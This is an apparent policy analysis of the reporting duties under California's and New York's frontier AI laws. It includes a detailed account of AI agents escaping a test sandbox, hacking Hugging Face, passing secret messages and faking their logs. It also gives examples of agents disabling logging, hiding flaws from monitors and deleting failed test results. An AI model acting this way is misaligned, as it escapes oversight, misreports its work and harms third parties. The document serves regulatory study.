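| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Probably neither |

In the last row, the finished model is a frontier model, but neither company used enough computing power on its own. A court or DIGIT might instead attribute the total to B, since B produced the finished model. That would close the gap, but B may not know how much computing power A used. The first row may matter more for safety. B could remove A's safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning, and if it has no frontier model of its own, it wouldn't have to register, whatever its revenue.

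A developer whose revenue passes $500 million during the year has until the following 1 January to register. Section 1428 has no grace period after that date, although companies normally finish their accounts weeks or months later. Suppose a developer has taken in $455 million by the end of November 2027 and expects $40 million to $50 million in December. On 1 January 2028 it won't know whether it is a large frontier developer. The answer could depend on an accounting choice, such as whether to count the full price customers pay through a cloud reseller or only the part the reseller passes on.

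If the company registers and turns out to have taken in $497 million, it may have taken on a bill it didn't owe. If it waits and the total is $503 million, it has been operating illegally since January 1. DIGIT has some room to be lenient because, under section 1428, it "may" impose the daily fine. It could announce that it won't fine a newly large developer that registers within, say, 90 days of the end of the year.

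The timing is less clear after a takeover. Suppose a group with $5 billion in revenue buys a frontier developer with $200 million in July 2027. On one reading, the developer becomes large on the day the sale closes, because its new affiliate's 2026 revenue was far above the threshold. On another, the two companies' revenues are combined only for the period when they were affiliates, so the developer has until January to register. The cautious course is to register before the sale closes, since the ban applies as soon as the developer counts as large.

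A company whose revenue falls below $500 million in 2028 stops being a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029. Section 1428 has no procedure for removing the company's name from the published list, so DIGIT will have to decide whether to delete the entry or mark it as out of date.

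## Receiving reports of critical safety incidents

A frontier developer that is too small to register must still report critical safety incidents. Of the three reporting rules, only California's was in force in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. Cal OES concluded that the law had not required a report.

### The four kinds of incident

All three states define a critical safety incident the same way, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The table follows the New York text published by the State Senate. The short names and the examples in the last column are illustrative.

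| Kind of incident | What else must be true | A serious event that doesn't qualify |
|---|---|---|
| **Weight theft:** someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury results | Spies steal the weights but haven't yet hurt anyone |
| **Catastrophic harm:** a catastrophic risk comes about | Harm results, probably to more than 50 people or over $1 billion of property | A model's unsupervised cyberattack costs hospitals $900 million but injures nobody |
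| **Loss of control** of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury results | A model runs openly on outside servers for a week and its developer can't stop it |
| **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | A model hides a harmless shortcut in its coding work |

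If developers have to report the theft of a model's weights only after someone is injured, the state may never receive a report. A developer may discover the theft within hours, but the thieves could spend months removing the safeguards before they use the model. If they eventually hurt someone, they are unlikely to tell anyone which model helped them, so the developer may never learn that its model was involved.

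The law sets no minimum severity for bodily injury. If a developer loses control of a model running laboratory equipment, and the equipment breaks a technician's wrist, the developer must file a report. If the model instead destroys $900 million worth of data and hurts nobody, the developer does not have to report it unless the event also counts as deception.

The catastrophic harm category is less clear. The legislators described it as "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and Arnold and Llerena take this to mean harm on the full statutory scale. If a model gave criminals expert help in releasing a pathogen that could have killed thousands, but only ten people fell ill, a looser reading would still require the developer to report, because a catastrophic risk materialized and harmed people. The wording allows that reading, and DIGIT could adopt it by rule, though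 Cal OES couldn't.

A developer may also have a defense if the information was already public, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. If the criminals' instructions also appeared in a published paper, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report, even if more than 50 people died.

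Deception is the only category under which officials can get a warning before anyone is hurt, but the developer has to judge whether the event meets all of the category's conditions.

New York's original bill would have covered more incidents. It made an incident reportable if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the San Francisco Public Press. A spokesman for the bill's author said this could include events that hadn't yet led to harm, and the listed events included theft or escape of a model. New York's legislators dropped that test when they adopted California's definitions. A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53's reporting system as a way to track "severe or high-risk events", but the system excludes most high-risk events that don't cause injury.

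### What a report contains

The report has the same four required parts in California and New York. The developer must give:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A short report on the laboratory accident could be complete without explaining why the stop command failed. For example, it could read: "On 8 January 2027, we lost control of a model and it injured someone. The model was running laboratory equipment when it ignored a stop command and broke a technician's wrist. We were using the model internally."

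Having to explain why an event meets the legal definition may discourage some companies from reporting, since staff may not yet know what happened. If they are unsure whether a model deceived them, their lawyers may conclude that they have nothing to write in that part of the form and so no report to file.

Both laws require a reporting mechanism that "includes" the four items, so Cal OES and DIGIT can probably add questions. Arnold and Llerena suggest several useful ones, such as how the company noticed the problem, how long that took, whether similar events had happened before and whether the harm is continuing. DIGIT could try to require answers through its rules, while Cal OES would probably have to rely on developers' cooperation.

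A developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report, but neither state requires one. A developer could therefore report an injury on the third day, find the cause in the third week and not amend its report.

Members of the public who use the same mechanism might be researchers who have seen a model misbehave, or staff at a company whose systems a model has attacked. They often will not be able to complete the whole form, because outsiders rarely know whether a developer was using a model internally.

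California also encourages developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the computing threshold, according to the text of its reporting section on CounselStack. New York has no equivalent clause. These reports would be useful because smaller models can still cause serious accidents, but companies gain little from submitting them.

Cal OES accepts reports through a secure online portal linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Developers and members of the public use the same link, and large developers also use it to send their internal-use summaries.

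### Deadlines

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. New York gives it 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. In both states, if the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, a fire department or a public health agency, within 24 hours.

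Suppose a developer has enough evidence for a reasonable belief at 10:00 on Friday 8 January 2027, and its staff discover at 16:00 that the incident is putting lives at risk.

| Time | What the developer must have done |
|---|---|
| Saturday 9 January, 16:00 | Told an appropriate authority about the danger |
| Monday 11 January, 10:00 | Reported to DIGIT in New York |
| Saturday 23 January | Reported to Cal OES in California |

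Two of the three days New York allows for reporting fall on a weekend, so the company needs someone who can log in to the portal and approve a report on a Sunday. California's general rule for counting legal deadlines would probably move the state's Saturday deadline to Monday 25 January.

The developer could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when its investigators confirmed the cause on Friday 15 January, which would move California's deadline to 30 January. That argument is harder to make in New York, where the law refers to a reasonable belief. But New York's law joins its two starting points with "or", so a company might claim that it can choose the later one. That would defeat the purpose of including the earlier one, so a careful company would count from whichever came first.

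The 24-hour rule covers less than it appears to because it applies only to critical safety incidents. Suppose a developer loses control of a model that is interfering with a hospital's equipment, and the model has endangered patients but injured no one. The event doesn't yet count as loss of control under the statute, so unless it qualifies as deception, the state AI laws don't require the developer to warn anyone until a patient is hurt. Other laws might, and most companies would presumably call the hospital anyway.

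DFS gives banks the same 72 hours for cybersecurity incidents. Federal bank regulators give banks 36 hours, and their rule also covers incidents that are reasonably likely to cause serious disruption but haven't yet. This makes the federal rule a better source of early warning than any of the state AI laws.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a public platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of the usual safeguards turned down. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had tried to isolate the models from the internet, but they got around the restrictions and exchanged messages through unauthorized channels.

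Between 10 and 12 July 2026, the models broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data while looking for ways to pass the test. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents, copies of the models working on separate tasks, found the improvised message board, and 700 joined the attack.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. An OpenAI security alert led to an investigation on 19 July, and the company linked the intrusion to its models the next day. It publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

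Deception is the only category of critical safety incident that could still cover this one. Nobody died or suffered a bodily injury, so the incident can't count as weight theft or loss of control under the statutes, even though the models had escaped OpenAI's control. It also doesn't count as catastrophic harm on the usual reading. The models did two things on the statutory list, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading their developer's control, but Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited.

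**Did the models deceive OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring?** In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the models might have, but might also have simply tried everything available to solve the task. Nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the models had hidden what they were doing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that, according to Mission Local, found the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log that a developer relies on for monitoring is a fairly clear case of deception, so this condition was probably met.

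**Did it happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior?** KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading. The exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, while OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking in a contained environment. OpenAI's account also supports their position, because the unauthorized messages began during training runs in May, before the July evaluation.

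Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet is that the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases its capacity for harm, and this break-in fell far short of mass injury or $1 billion in damage. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it showed that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. It would be odd for a developer to describe an event that way and also maintain that it revealed no material increase in risk.

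The statutes provide no baseline for measuring an increase in risk. DIGIT could use the capability thresholds that large developers must set in their frontier AI frameworks. OpenAI already assesses whether its models have reached such thresholds. Less than a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, it said that its forthcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, according to Fortune (2026). A rule could presume that the risk has materially increased when a model deceives its developer and its abilities exceed such a threshold.

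After the August findings, it was reasonable to argue that OpenAI had to report, but the outcome still depended on that last condition. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, had already told a legislative hearing on 10 August, 16 days before the two investigations came out, that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. A Cal OES spokesperson later told the outlet that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

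It is unclear whether OpenAI told Cal OES anyway. According to KQED, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED doesn't name those authorities. A voluntary report would be confidential, and Snow commented only on whether the law required one.

If the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it in California, counting from 20 July. New York's 72-hour deadline was not in force, but it would have fallen on 23 July. OpenAI made its public statement before both dates.

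But in late May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how significant those observations were. The statutes don't specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. If the team's observations had amounted to discovery, California would have required a report by mid-June, weeks before the models reached Hugging Face.

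OpenAI's successive accounts also show how much a quick report can miss. In its first, OpenAI (2026) described the break-in and called its findings preliminary. A week later it added that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. By late August it had traced the messages back to 12 May. A report filed within 72 hours and never amended would have left officials without much of the most useful information.

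### California's record so far

No developer is publicly known to have filed a critical safety incident report in California in 2026. Reports could have been filed without the public knowing, because they are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, Cal OES must publish anonymized totals, which should show whether it received any.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An office that receives no reports can't tell whether developers had no reportable incidents, failed to notice some or decided not to report them.

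Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts similar to OpenAI's within days of its disclosure, and none of the incidents triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

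The largest number comes from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified.

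The figure of 80 comes from one side in a lawsuit, and some of the cases may have been minor. It also doesn't show that OpenAI broke the reporting rule, since most or all of the cases could fall outside the definition. But Bonta's office learned of the 80 cases through its own inquiries, which shows how little the rule covers. Bonta based the suit on public nuisance and the state's unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

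### Too few reports or too many

The narrow definition is probably the main cause of under-reporting, but a broader one wouldn't solve it entirely. Developers judge their own incidents, and a report can attract a lawsuit. Illinois increases that risk by sending every report straight to its attorney general. Developers also can't report incidents they haven't noticed, as OpenAI's experience in May and June shows. In New York, smaller frontier developers have less reason to report, because the civil penalty for failing to do so applies only to large ones.

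A very broad definition of a critical safety incident would draw too many reports of harmless events. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the federal government, and bankers have long complained that fear of penalties makes them report harmless ones too. Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could examine closely.

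Frontier AI is a much smaller industry. If five developers each had 80 incidents a year, an office would receive 400 reports, or roughly eight a week. A small technical team could read that many if most were short. But staff might spend their time on routine test failures and be slow to notice an important report.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies report events that would change officials' understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behavior, signs of advanced biological or cyber abilities, and failures of safety or security. They would include model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. To limit the burden, they would allow more time for events that don't need an emergency response and let companies send a brief notice first and the details later. They also suggest letting companies combine and anonymize some reports, though an office couldn't follow up on an incident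 without knowing which company had it.

California may change its law. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations include expanded incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). State officials consulted Cal OES when they prepared them. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, has also asked for a stronger SB 53.

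The recommendations would cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In the January example, the California report would then be due at 10:00 on Sunday 10 January, a day before New York's. California legislators can introduce bills to carry out the recommendations when they return on 7 December.

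A shorter deadline would have made no difference in July, because Cal OES said the law didn't require a report. Widening the definition of a critical safety incident matters more. If legislators also shorten the deadline, they should require a follow-up report, perhaps after 30 days, because a company will know much less after two days than after a month.

### What the office does with a report

Cal OES and DIGIT must review the reports that developers send and may review those from the public. The laws set no deadline for the review and don't describe what it involves. They also don't require either office to reply, investigate or tell the developer to do anything, so reading a report and filing it probably satisfies the law.

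The agencies therefore have to sort the reports by urgency themselves. *Trust but Verify*, the study of California's law whose lead writer is Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, lists how they do so among the early design choices that will shape for years how California manages AI risks. Michael Chen, a member of the study's writing group, has since joined Cal OES.

A sensible procedure would have staff first check whether anyone is still in danger, then whether the model is still running and whether other companies have the same weakness. Staff can decide later whether the event meets the legal definition, since the answer rarely affects what officials need to do in the first few hours.

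Suppose two reports arrive on the same morning. In one, a developer describes a broken wrist and says it has shut the model down. In the other, a software company that isn't a frontier developer says an AI agent has been breaking into its servers since the night before. The wrist injury clearly meets the definition and the office must review it, but the developer has already dealt with the danger. The software company's report may not meet the definition, and the law makes reviewing it optional, but the office should review it first because the attack is still going on.

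The July incident could have reached Cal OES in the same way. Hugging Face knew about the attack several days before OpenAI discovered its own part in it, and could have reported it through the public side of the portal. A Cal OES official who read such a report on 16 July could have asked the handful of companies with sufficiently capable models whether any of their tests had gone wrong. On that date, three days before OpenAI's security alert, its agents were still moving through the company's internal systems.

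## Receiving regular summaries of risks from models used inside companies

Frontier developers may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and they never release some models. The main model in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a research model of that kind. Internal use doesn't count as deployment, so even heavy internal use doesn't require a transparency report. Internal-use summaries are the only regular filings that either state requires about such models.

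### What outsiders can't see

When a company sells access to a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only by employees produces no such signals.

Internal models can also be riskier than public ones. Companies usually train public models to refuse harmful requests, but their researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Staff may let an internal model read and change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. An employee with the right permissions could maliciously or carelessly rewrite the model's instructions.

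Companies already rely heavily on these models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has set a goal of a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Models that help build their successors also affect the products the public later uses. If an internal model introduced a flaw into the code that trained the next one, customers could eventually use a flawed product, and that product's transparency report wouldn't have to mention the older model.

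### The duty in each state

In both states, a large frontier developer must send the state office a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. It must do this every quarter, unless it has a different reasonable schedule.

New York and California differ on who controls the schedule for these summaries, although Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes their requirements as matching. California lets the developer specify a different schedule and notify Cal OES in writing. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the developer can only request a different schedule, which must be "agreed upon by the office".

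In California, a developer that would rather report once a year can switch by notifying Cal OES. Cal OES could object if it thought a year was unreasonable, but only the attorney general can bring an enforcement action, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements*. In New York, the developer must keep reporting every three months until DIGIT agrees to the change.

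DFS also tells developers in its guidance to file within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, National Law Review reports. The first quarter that New York's law covers ends on 31 March 2027, so the first summaries should be due on 30 April. The next deadlines would be 30 July, 30 October and 30 January 2028. DFS could conceivably expect a summary of the last quarter of 2026 by 30 January 2027, but the law wasn't in force during that quarter. National Law Review advises developers to confirm the reporting period.

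The 30 days add to the delay. If a company finishes an assessment on 2 January 2027, DIGIT may not receive the summary until 30 April, 118 days later. By then, the company may have retrained the model several times or replaced it.

California sets no fixed filing dates. Developers' duty to send summaries began on 1 January 2026, so a developer on the default schedule should have sent its first by about the start of April and its third by about the start of October. The public may never find out whether any arrived, because the summaries are confidential and Cal OES's annual reports will cover only critical safety incidents.

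In California, developers submit the summaries through Cal OES's incident-reporting portal. New York's law requires DIGIT to set up a confidential way to submit them, and the RAISE Portal is the obvious choice. A developer can use New York's dates as its California schedule and send both offices the same document.

### What the wording leaves out

The laws require a summary of "any assessment", but this clause doesn't require companies to make assessments. A company that made none during a quarter may have nothing to send, and neither law requires it to say so. To the office, that would look the same as a missed deadline. DIGIT could solve this with a rule requiring a one-line filing in those quarters.

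Neither law defines "internal use". The definition of catastrophic risk lists a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model as separate activities, so a company could argue that training runs and tests are development rather than use. On that reading, the summaries would leave out assessments of the risks in tests like OpenAI's in July 2026. A broader reading seems closer to the purpose of the law, because a model that escapes during a test is as dangerous as one that escapes while doing office work.

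The threshold for catastrophic risk also keeps early warnings out of the summaries. For example, engineers might find that a coding agent has been deleting failed test results to make its work look better. If they treat this as a reliability problem, and nobody considers whether the same behavior could contribute to mass injury, the company has no assessment of catastrophic risk to summarize.

When a company does have an assessment, the law sets almost no requirements for the summary. It doesn't have to name the model, state how much computing power was used to train it, report any measure of its abilities, or describe the tests. A complete summary might read: "In the first quarter of 2027 we assessed the catastrophic risk from internal use of our frontier models and found it acceptable under our framework."

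The public transparency report for a released model must contain more than that, including the assessment results. A company could therefore tell the public more about a released model than it tells the state in confidence about a more capable model it has not released.

Developers keep their risk assessments and owe Cal OES only summaries, though ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) describes them as reporting the assessments.

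Both states' bans on materially false statements also cover the summaries. A company whose tests showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon would break the law if its summary called the risk negligible, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. But an official who has only the summary could not tell that it was false.

### How far the published framework helps

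A large developer's frontier AI framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework is binding, so the company must carry out any assessment it promises there. How much this helps depends on what the company promises. The commitments in the table are invented.

| Commitment in the framework | What the office can expect |
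|---|---|
| "We assess every frontier model before staff use it for routine work, and every quarter after that." | A summary every quarter |
| "We assess a model before we use it extensively inside the company." | Perhaps one summary per model, when the company decides that its use has become extensive |
| "We assess internal risks as appropriate." | Possibly nothing |

New York could challenge the last commitment, because its law requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. The second commitment is harder to challenge because it follows the statute, which requires the framework to cover how the company reviews its assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper note that neither state defines "extensively". The word could refer to how long or how much staff use a model, or to how much the company depends on the results.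 One engineer running 5,000 copies of a model day and night seems like more extensive use than thirty researchers each trying it for an afternoon, but a company that counted users could conclude the opposite.

The framework is most useful to an official who reads it alongside the summary. If the company promises in its framework to test for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but its summary covers only the first two, the official can ask about the loss-of-control tests.

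### The three gaps

Kwon and Casper compare California's and New York's laws with the European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice, and with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They argue that all four take from product regulation the assumption that a company finishes developing something and then sells it, and that the danger starts with the sale. They identify three gaps that result from this assumption.

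The two state laws deal with internal use more explicitly than the others, but their scope is unclear because they don't define "extensively". The federal bill would cover developers even if they never released a model, but its main sanction is a ban on releasing a model without complying, which would have little effect on a company that never intends to release it.

The EU AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service "for own use", and its exemption for scientific research probably doesn't cover models that speed up commercial development. Kwon and Casper conclude that most general-purpose models used inside companies would fall under the Act, because one of its recitals (explanatory passages without binding force) treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The same recital makes an exception for purely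 internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could try to rely on that exception, but its argument would be weak for a model that writes the code for the company's products.

Assessments at fixed times can miss later changes to a model. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February retraining it every day on company code and connecting it to new tools. By March, the model may be able to do far more than it could in January. Neither state requires a new disclosure before the next quarterly summary unless the company's own criteria call for one, and the company may have judged each small change immaterial.

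The EU's code instead ties reassessment to events, such as a large increase in computing power or access to new tools. That suits models that change constantly. But the developer still decides whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety case, so in Europe too it can make a series of small changes without reassessing the model.

A regulator can't easily demand documents about a model without knowing that it exists. The federal bill would let officials request code, training data and even model weights, far more than either state can demand under these laws, but they would first have to know whom to ask. New York's registration rule identifies developers but not their internal models. Incident reports and whistleblowers can reveal failures, but they don't show officials how the models normally operate.

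The EU's code requires detailed reports on models placed on the market. Kwon and Casper say that for a purely internal model, European regulators would mainly see the developer's general safety framework and any serious incident reports. This seems to conflict with their earlier conclusion that the Act treats most internal models as placed on the market, since those models would then seem to need detailed reports too. If purely internal models don't need them, the two states will receive information about internal models more regularly than the EU does. The two states' rules require the most frequent reporting of the four sets.

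More than 80 scientists will test advanced models at New York's new research center at Binghamton University, but they can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. DIGIT may pass summaries to other government bodies, possibly including the center, which is part of the state university system. Even then, the scientists would have only a description of an internal model and couldn't test the model itself.

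### Possible remedies

Kwon and Casper set out several ways to close the gaps without endorsing a particular one.

| Remedy | How it would work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Base duties on what a model does | Cover models that do work the company relies on, can reach sensitive systems or run with reduced safeguards | Officials depend on the company's description |
| Base duties on how much a model runs | Cover a model once the company has spent a set amount of computing power running it | The amount may be a poor guide to risk |
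| Reassess after certain events | Require a new assessment after a new ability, a new kind of task or a pattern of incidents | Companies may train models to pass the tests |
| Continuous oversight | Require records of every change, with visits by officials or automated monitoring | High cost, and officials need technical expertise |
| Fuller confidential reports | Add test data and methods, standards for an adequate assessment, and steps to take when risk is high | Officials need secure systems and technical expertise |
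| Stronger penalties | Scale fines to revenue, restrict releases or hold executives personally liable | Someone has to detect the violation first |

Kwon and Casper think a limit on computing power is easier to verify than a description of what a model does. That advantage is smaller for an internal model, because the company also holds the only records of how much the model ran.

Companies can fairly object that research is hard to distinguish from use. A team might make 200 slight variants of a model in a month and discard nearly all of them, and a separate filing on each would overwhelm the office with paperwork. Companies also worry about leaks, since an internal model may be more valuable than anything they sell. Kwon and Casper accept both concerns, but point out that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle commercially sensitive information. They think a model that would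 need safeguards if released should need comparable ones when staff use it.

Fuller reports are the most realistic next step, because both states already have a confidential channel for them. DIGIT could probably specify by rule what a summary must contain and define "internal use", while Cal OES would need the legislature to act.

### What a useful summary would contain

An official reading a summary needs to know which models it covers, what they are allowed to do, what the tests found and what has changed. The developer and the figures in the table are invented.

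| Topic | Summary that would probably comply | Summary an official could use |
|---|---|---|
| Models | "Our frontier models" | One unreleased model, trained with 4 × 10^26 operations and in use since 12 January |
| Use | Nothing | 3,000 employees; the model writes 85% of new code |
| Safeguards | "Appropriate safeguards" | 40 researchers use a version that never refuses; agents can edit training code, but a person must approve each run |
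| Results | "Acceptable risk" | The model hid a flaw from the company's monitors in 21 of 300 attempts, or 7%; the framework sets a limit of 5% |
| Changes | Nothing | Agents gained access to the main training computers on 20 February, after the tests |
| Minor incidents | Nothing | An agent switched off its own logging four times; engineers have explained three |
| Outside review | Nothing | One independent group read the full assessment and disputed its estimate of cyber risk |

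With the fuller version, an official could immediately ask why the company kept using a model that had exceeded the company's own limit, and whether it would repeat the tests now that the agents have more access. The next quarter's summary should answer both questions. If the 7% had fallen to 2% by then, the official would also want to know whether the company had improved its monitoring or just made the test easier.

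Anthropic has published something closer to the fuller version. In October 2025, it released a pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage work or otherwise act against the company's intentions, including when Anthropic's own staff used it. The report described how the model could do harm and gave evidence about its tendencies, its abilities and the company's monitoring. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible, and the research group METR reviewed the analysis. The model had been on sale for months, so the report doesn't show how much a company would write about a model its competitors had never seen.

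DIGIT also has some leverage before it writes any rules. If a developer asks to replace the quarterly schedule, DIGIT can refuse unless the new schedule is better. For example, it could accept summaries every six months if the developer also files one before giving any new model to most of its staff.

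## Checking published safety documents against what companies do

Large frontier developers send the states only short summaries of their internal risks, but publish the longest explanations of their safety work on their own websites. Anyone can read a company's frontier AI framework and the transparency report for its newest model, and ask whether the company did what it promised. A large developer that doesn't follow its own framework breaks the law in California, and will also do so in New York from January 2027 and in Illinois from 2028. But the California and New York laws require state offices to review only incident reports, not the frameworks.

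### What companies must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics that a framework must cover, and New York copied the list. The table summarizes the topics and shows what an official could compare with each promise.

| The framework must explain how the company... | Evidence to compare with it |
|---|---|
| uses national, international and industry standards | The standards it names |
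| sets and tests thresholds for dangerous abilities | Test results in transparency reports |
| applies safeguards when a model could be dangerous | Outsiders' attempts to get past the safeguards |
| reviews its assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company | Release dates and internal-use summaries |
| uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards | The third parties' own publications |
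| updates the framework, and decides when a changed model needs a new transparency report | Saved copies of earlier versions; product announcements |
| protects unreleased model weights from theft | News of thefts, and little else |
| identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | Incident reports and public accounts |
| makes sure its staff carry all this out | Almost nothing |
| manages risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight | Internal-use summaries |

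For security and internal management, only people who work inside the company can usually tell whether it keeps its promises.

A transparency report covers a single model. Besides basic facts and summaries of risk assessments, a large developer must summarize the other steps it took under its framework for that model. The summary of those steps is the easiest part to check because it should match the framework step by step. Companies may include the whole report in a system card, the long technical document that most big developers already publish with a new model. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois will also require large developers to publish their reports in a machine-readable format, so an official could use software to compare several companies at once.

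Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial. If it updates a chatbot every month and considers each update minor, it could publish one report and then no others for a year. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as a release.

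A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Neither state defines "material", and neither requires the company to publish a change before acting on it or to keep the old version online. An office that wants to compare versions therefore has to save its own copies. The text published by the New York State Senate lets DIGIT consider additional publication requirements. DIGIT could require companies to announce a change before it takes effect and to keep every earlier version on the same web page.

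A company may also redact what it publishes, but only when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. A proper note might read: "We removed two paragraphs describing our test questions about pathogens, because they could help someone make one." A note that only said "confidential" would fail because it doesn't describe the information or give a permitted reason.

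The company decides whether a redaction is necessary. Neither California nor New York requires it to send the full text to the state office, so an official who doubts the company's reason for a redaction can't simply read the original. The five-year rule at least preserves the full text as evidence for a later lawsuit.

### Comparing the promise, the release and the record

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that two outside groups will each spend four weeks testing the safeguards on any model that crosses its threshold for biological risk. On 5 March 2027 it releases such a model and states in the transparency report that one group tested the safeguards for ten days. In April, university researchers show that users can get past the safeguards by rephrasing their questions.

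An official with both documents could spot the missing group in an afternoon, without technical training. Its absence is good evidence of a violation, whether or not the model is dangerous. The April finding is weaker evidence, because a company can keep every promise and still have weak safeguards. It would matter legally if the company had written that the safeguards reliably stopped such questions, though the company could defend that statement if it had made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

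The developer might reply that it changed its framework on 1 March to require only one group and ten days of testing. It has until 31 March to publish that change, so on the day of the release the official is checking the model against a version the company says it has already replaced. Only the company's internal records would show whether it made the change before the release or invented it afterwards.

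As with internal-use summaries, if a framework is vague, the official has little to compare with what the company does. Making promises binding also gives companies a reason to promise less, and a careful company that writes a more detailed framework has more ways to break it. New York's "in detail" requirement should limit this vagueness, but California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" each topic.

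In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "high" for cyber abilities. The Midas Project argued that the framework required the company to add safeguards against misconduct by such a model, including deception and sabotage, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

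OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. It said its framework was ambiguously worded and was meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined high cyber ability with the ability to work alone for long periods. Its tests had not found that this model could work alone for long periods. Critics answered that the wording was clear and that OpenAI's evidence about long periods of work was indirect. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI nine months later, he relied on other laws and events.

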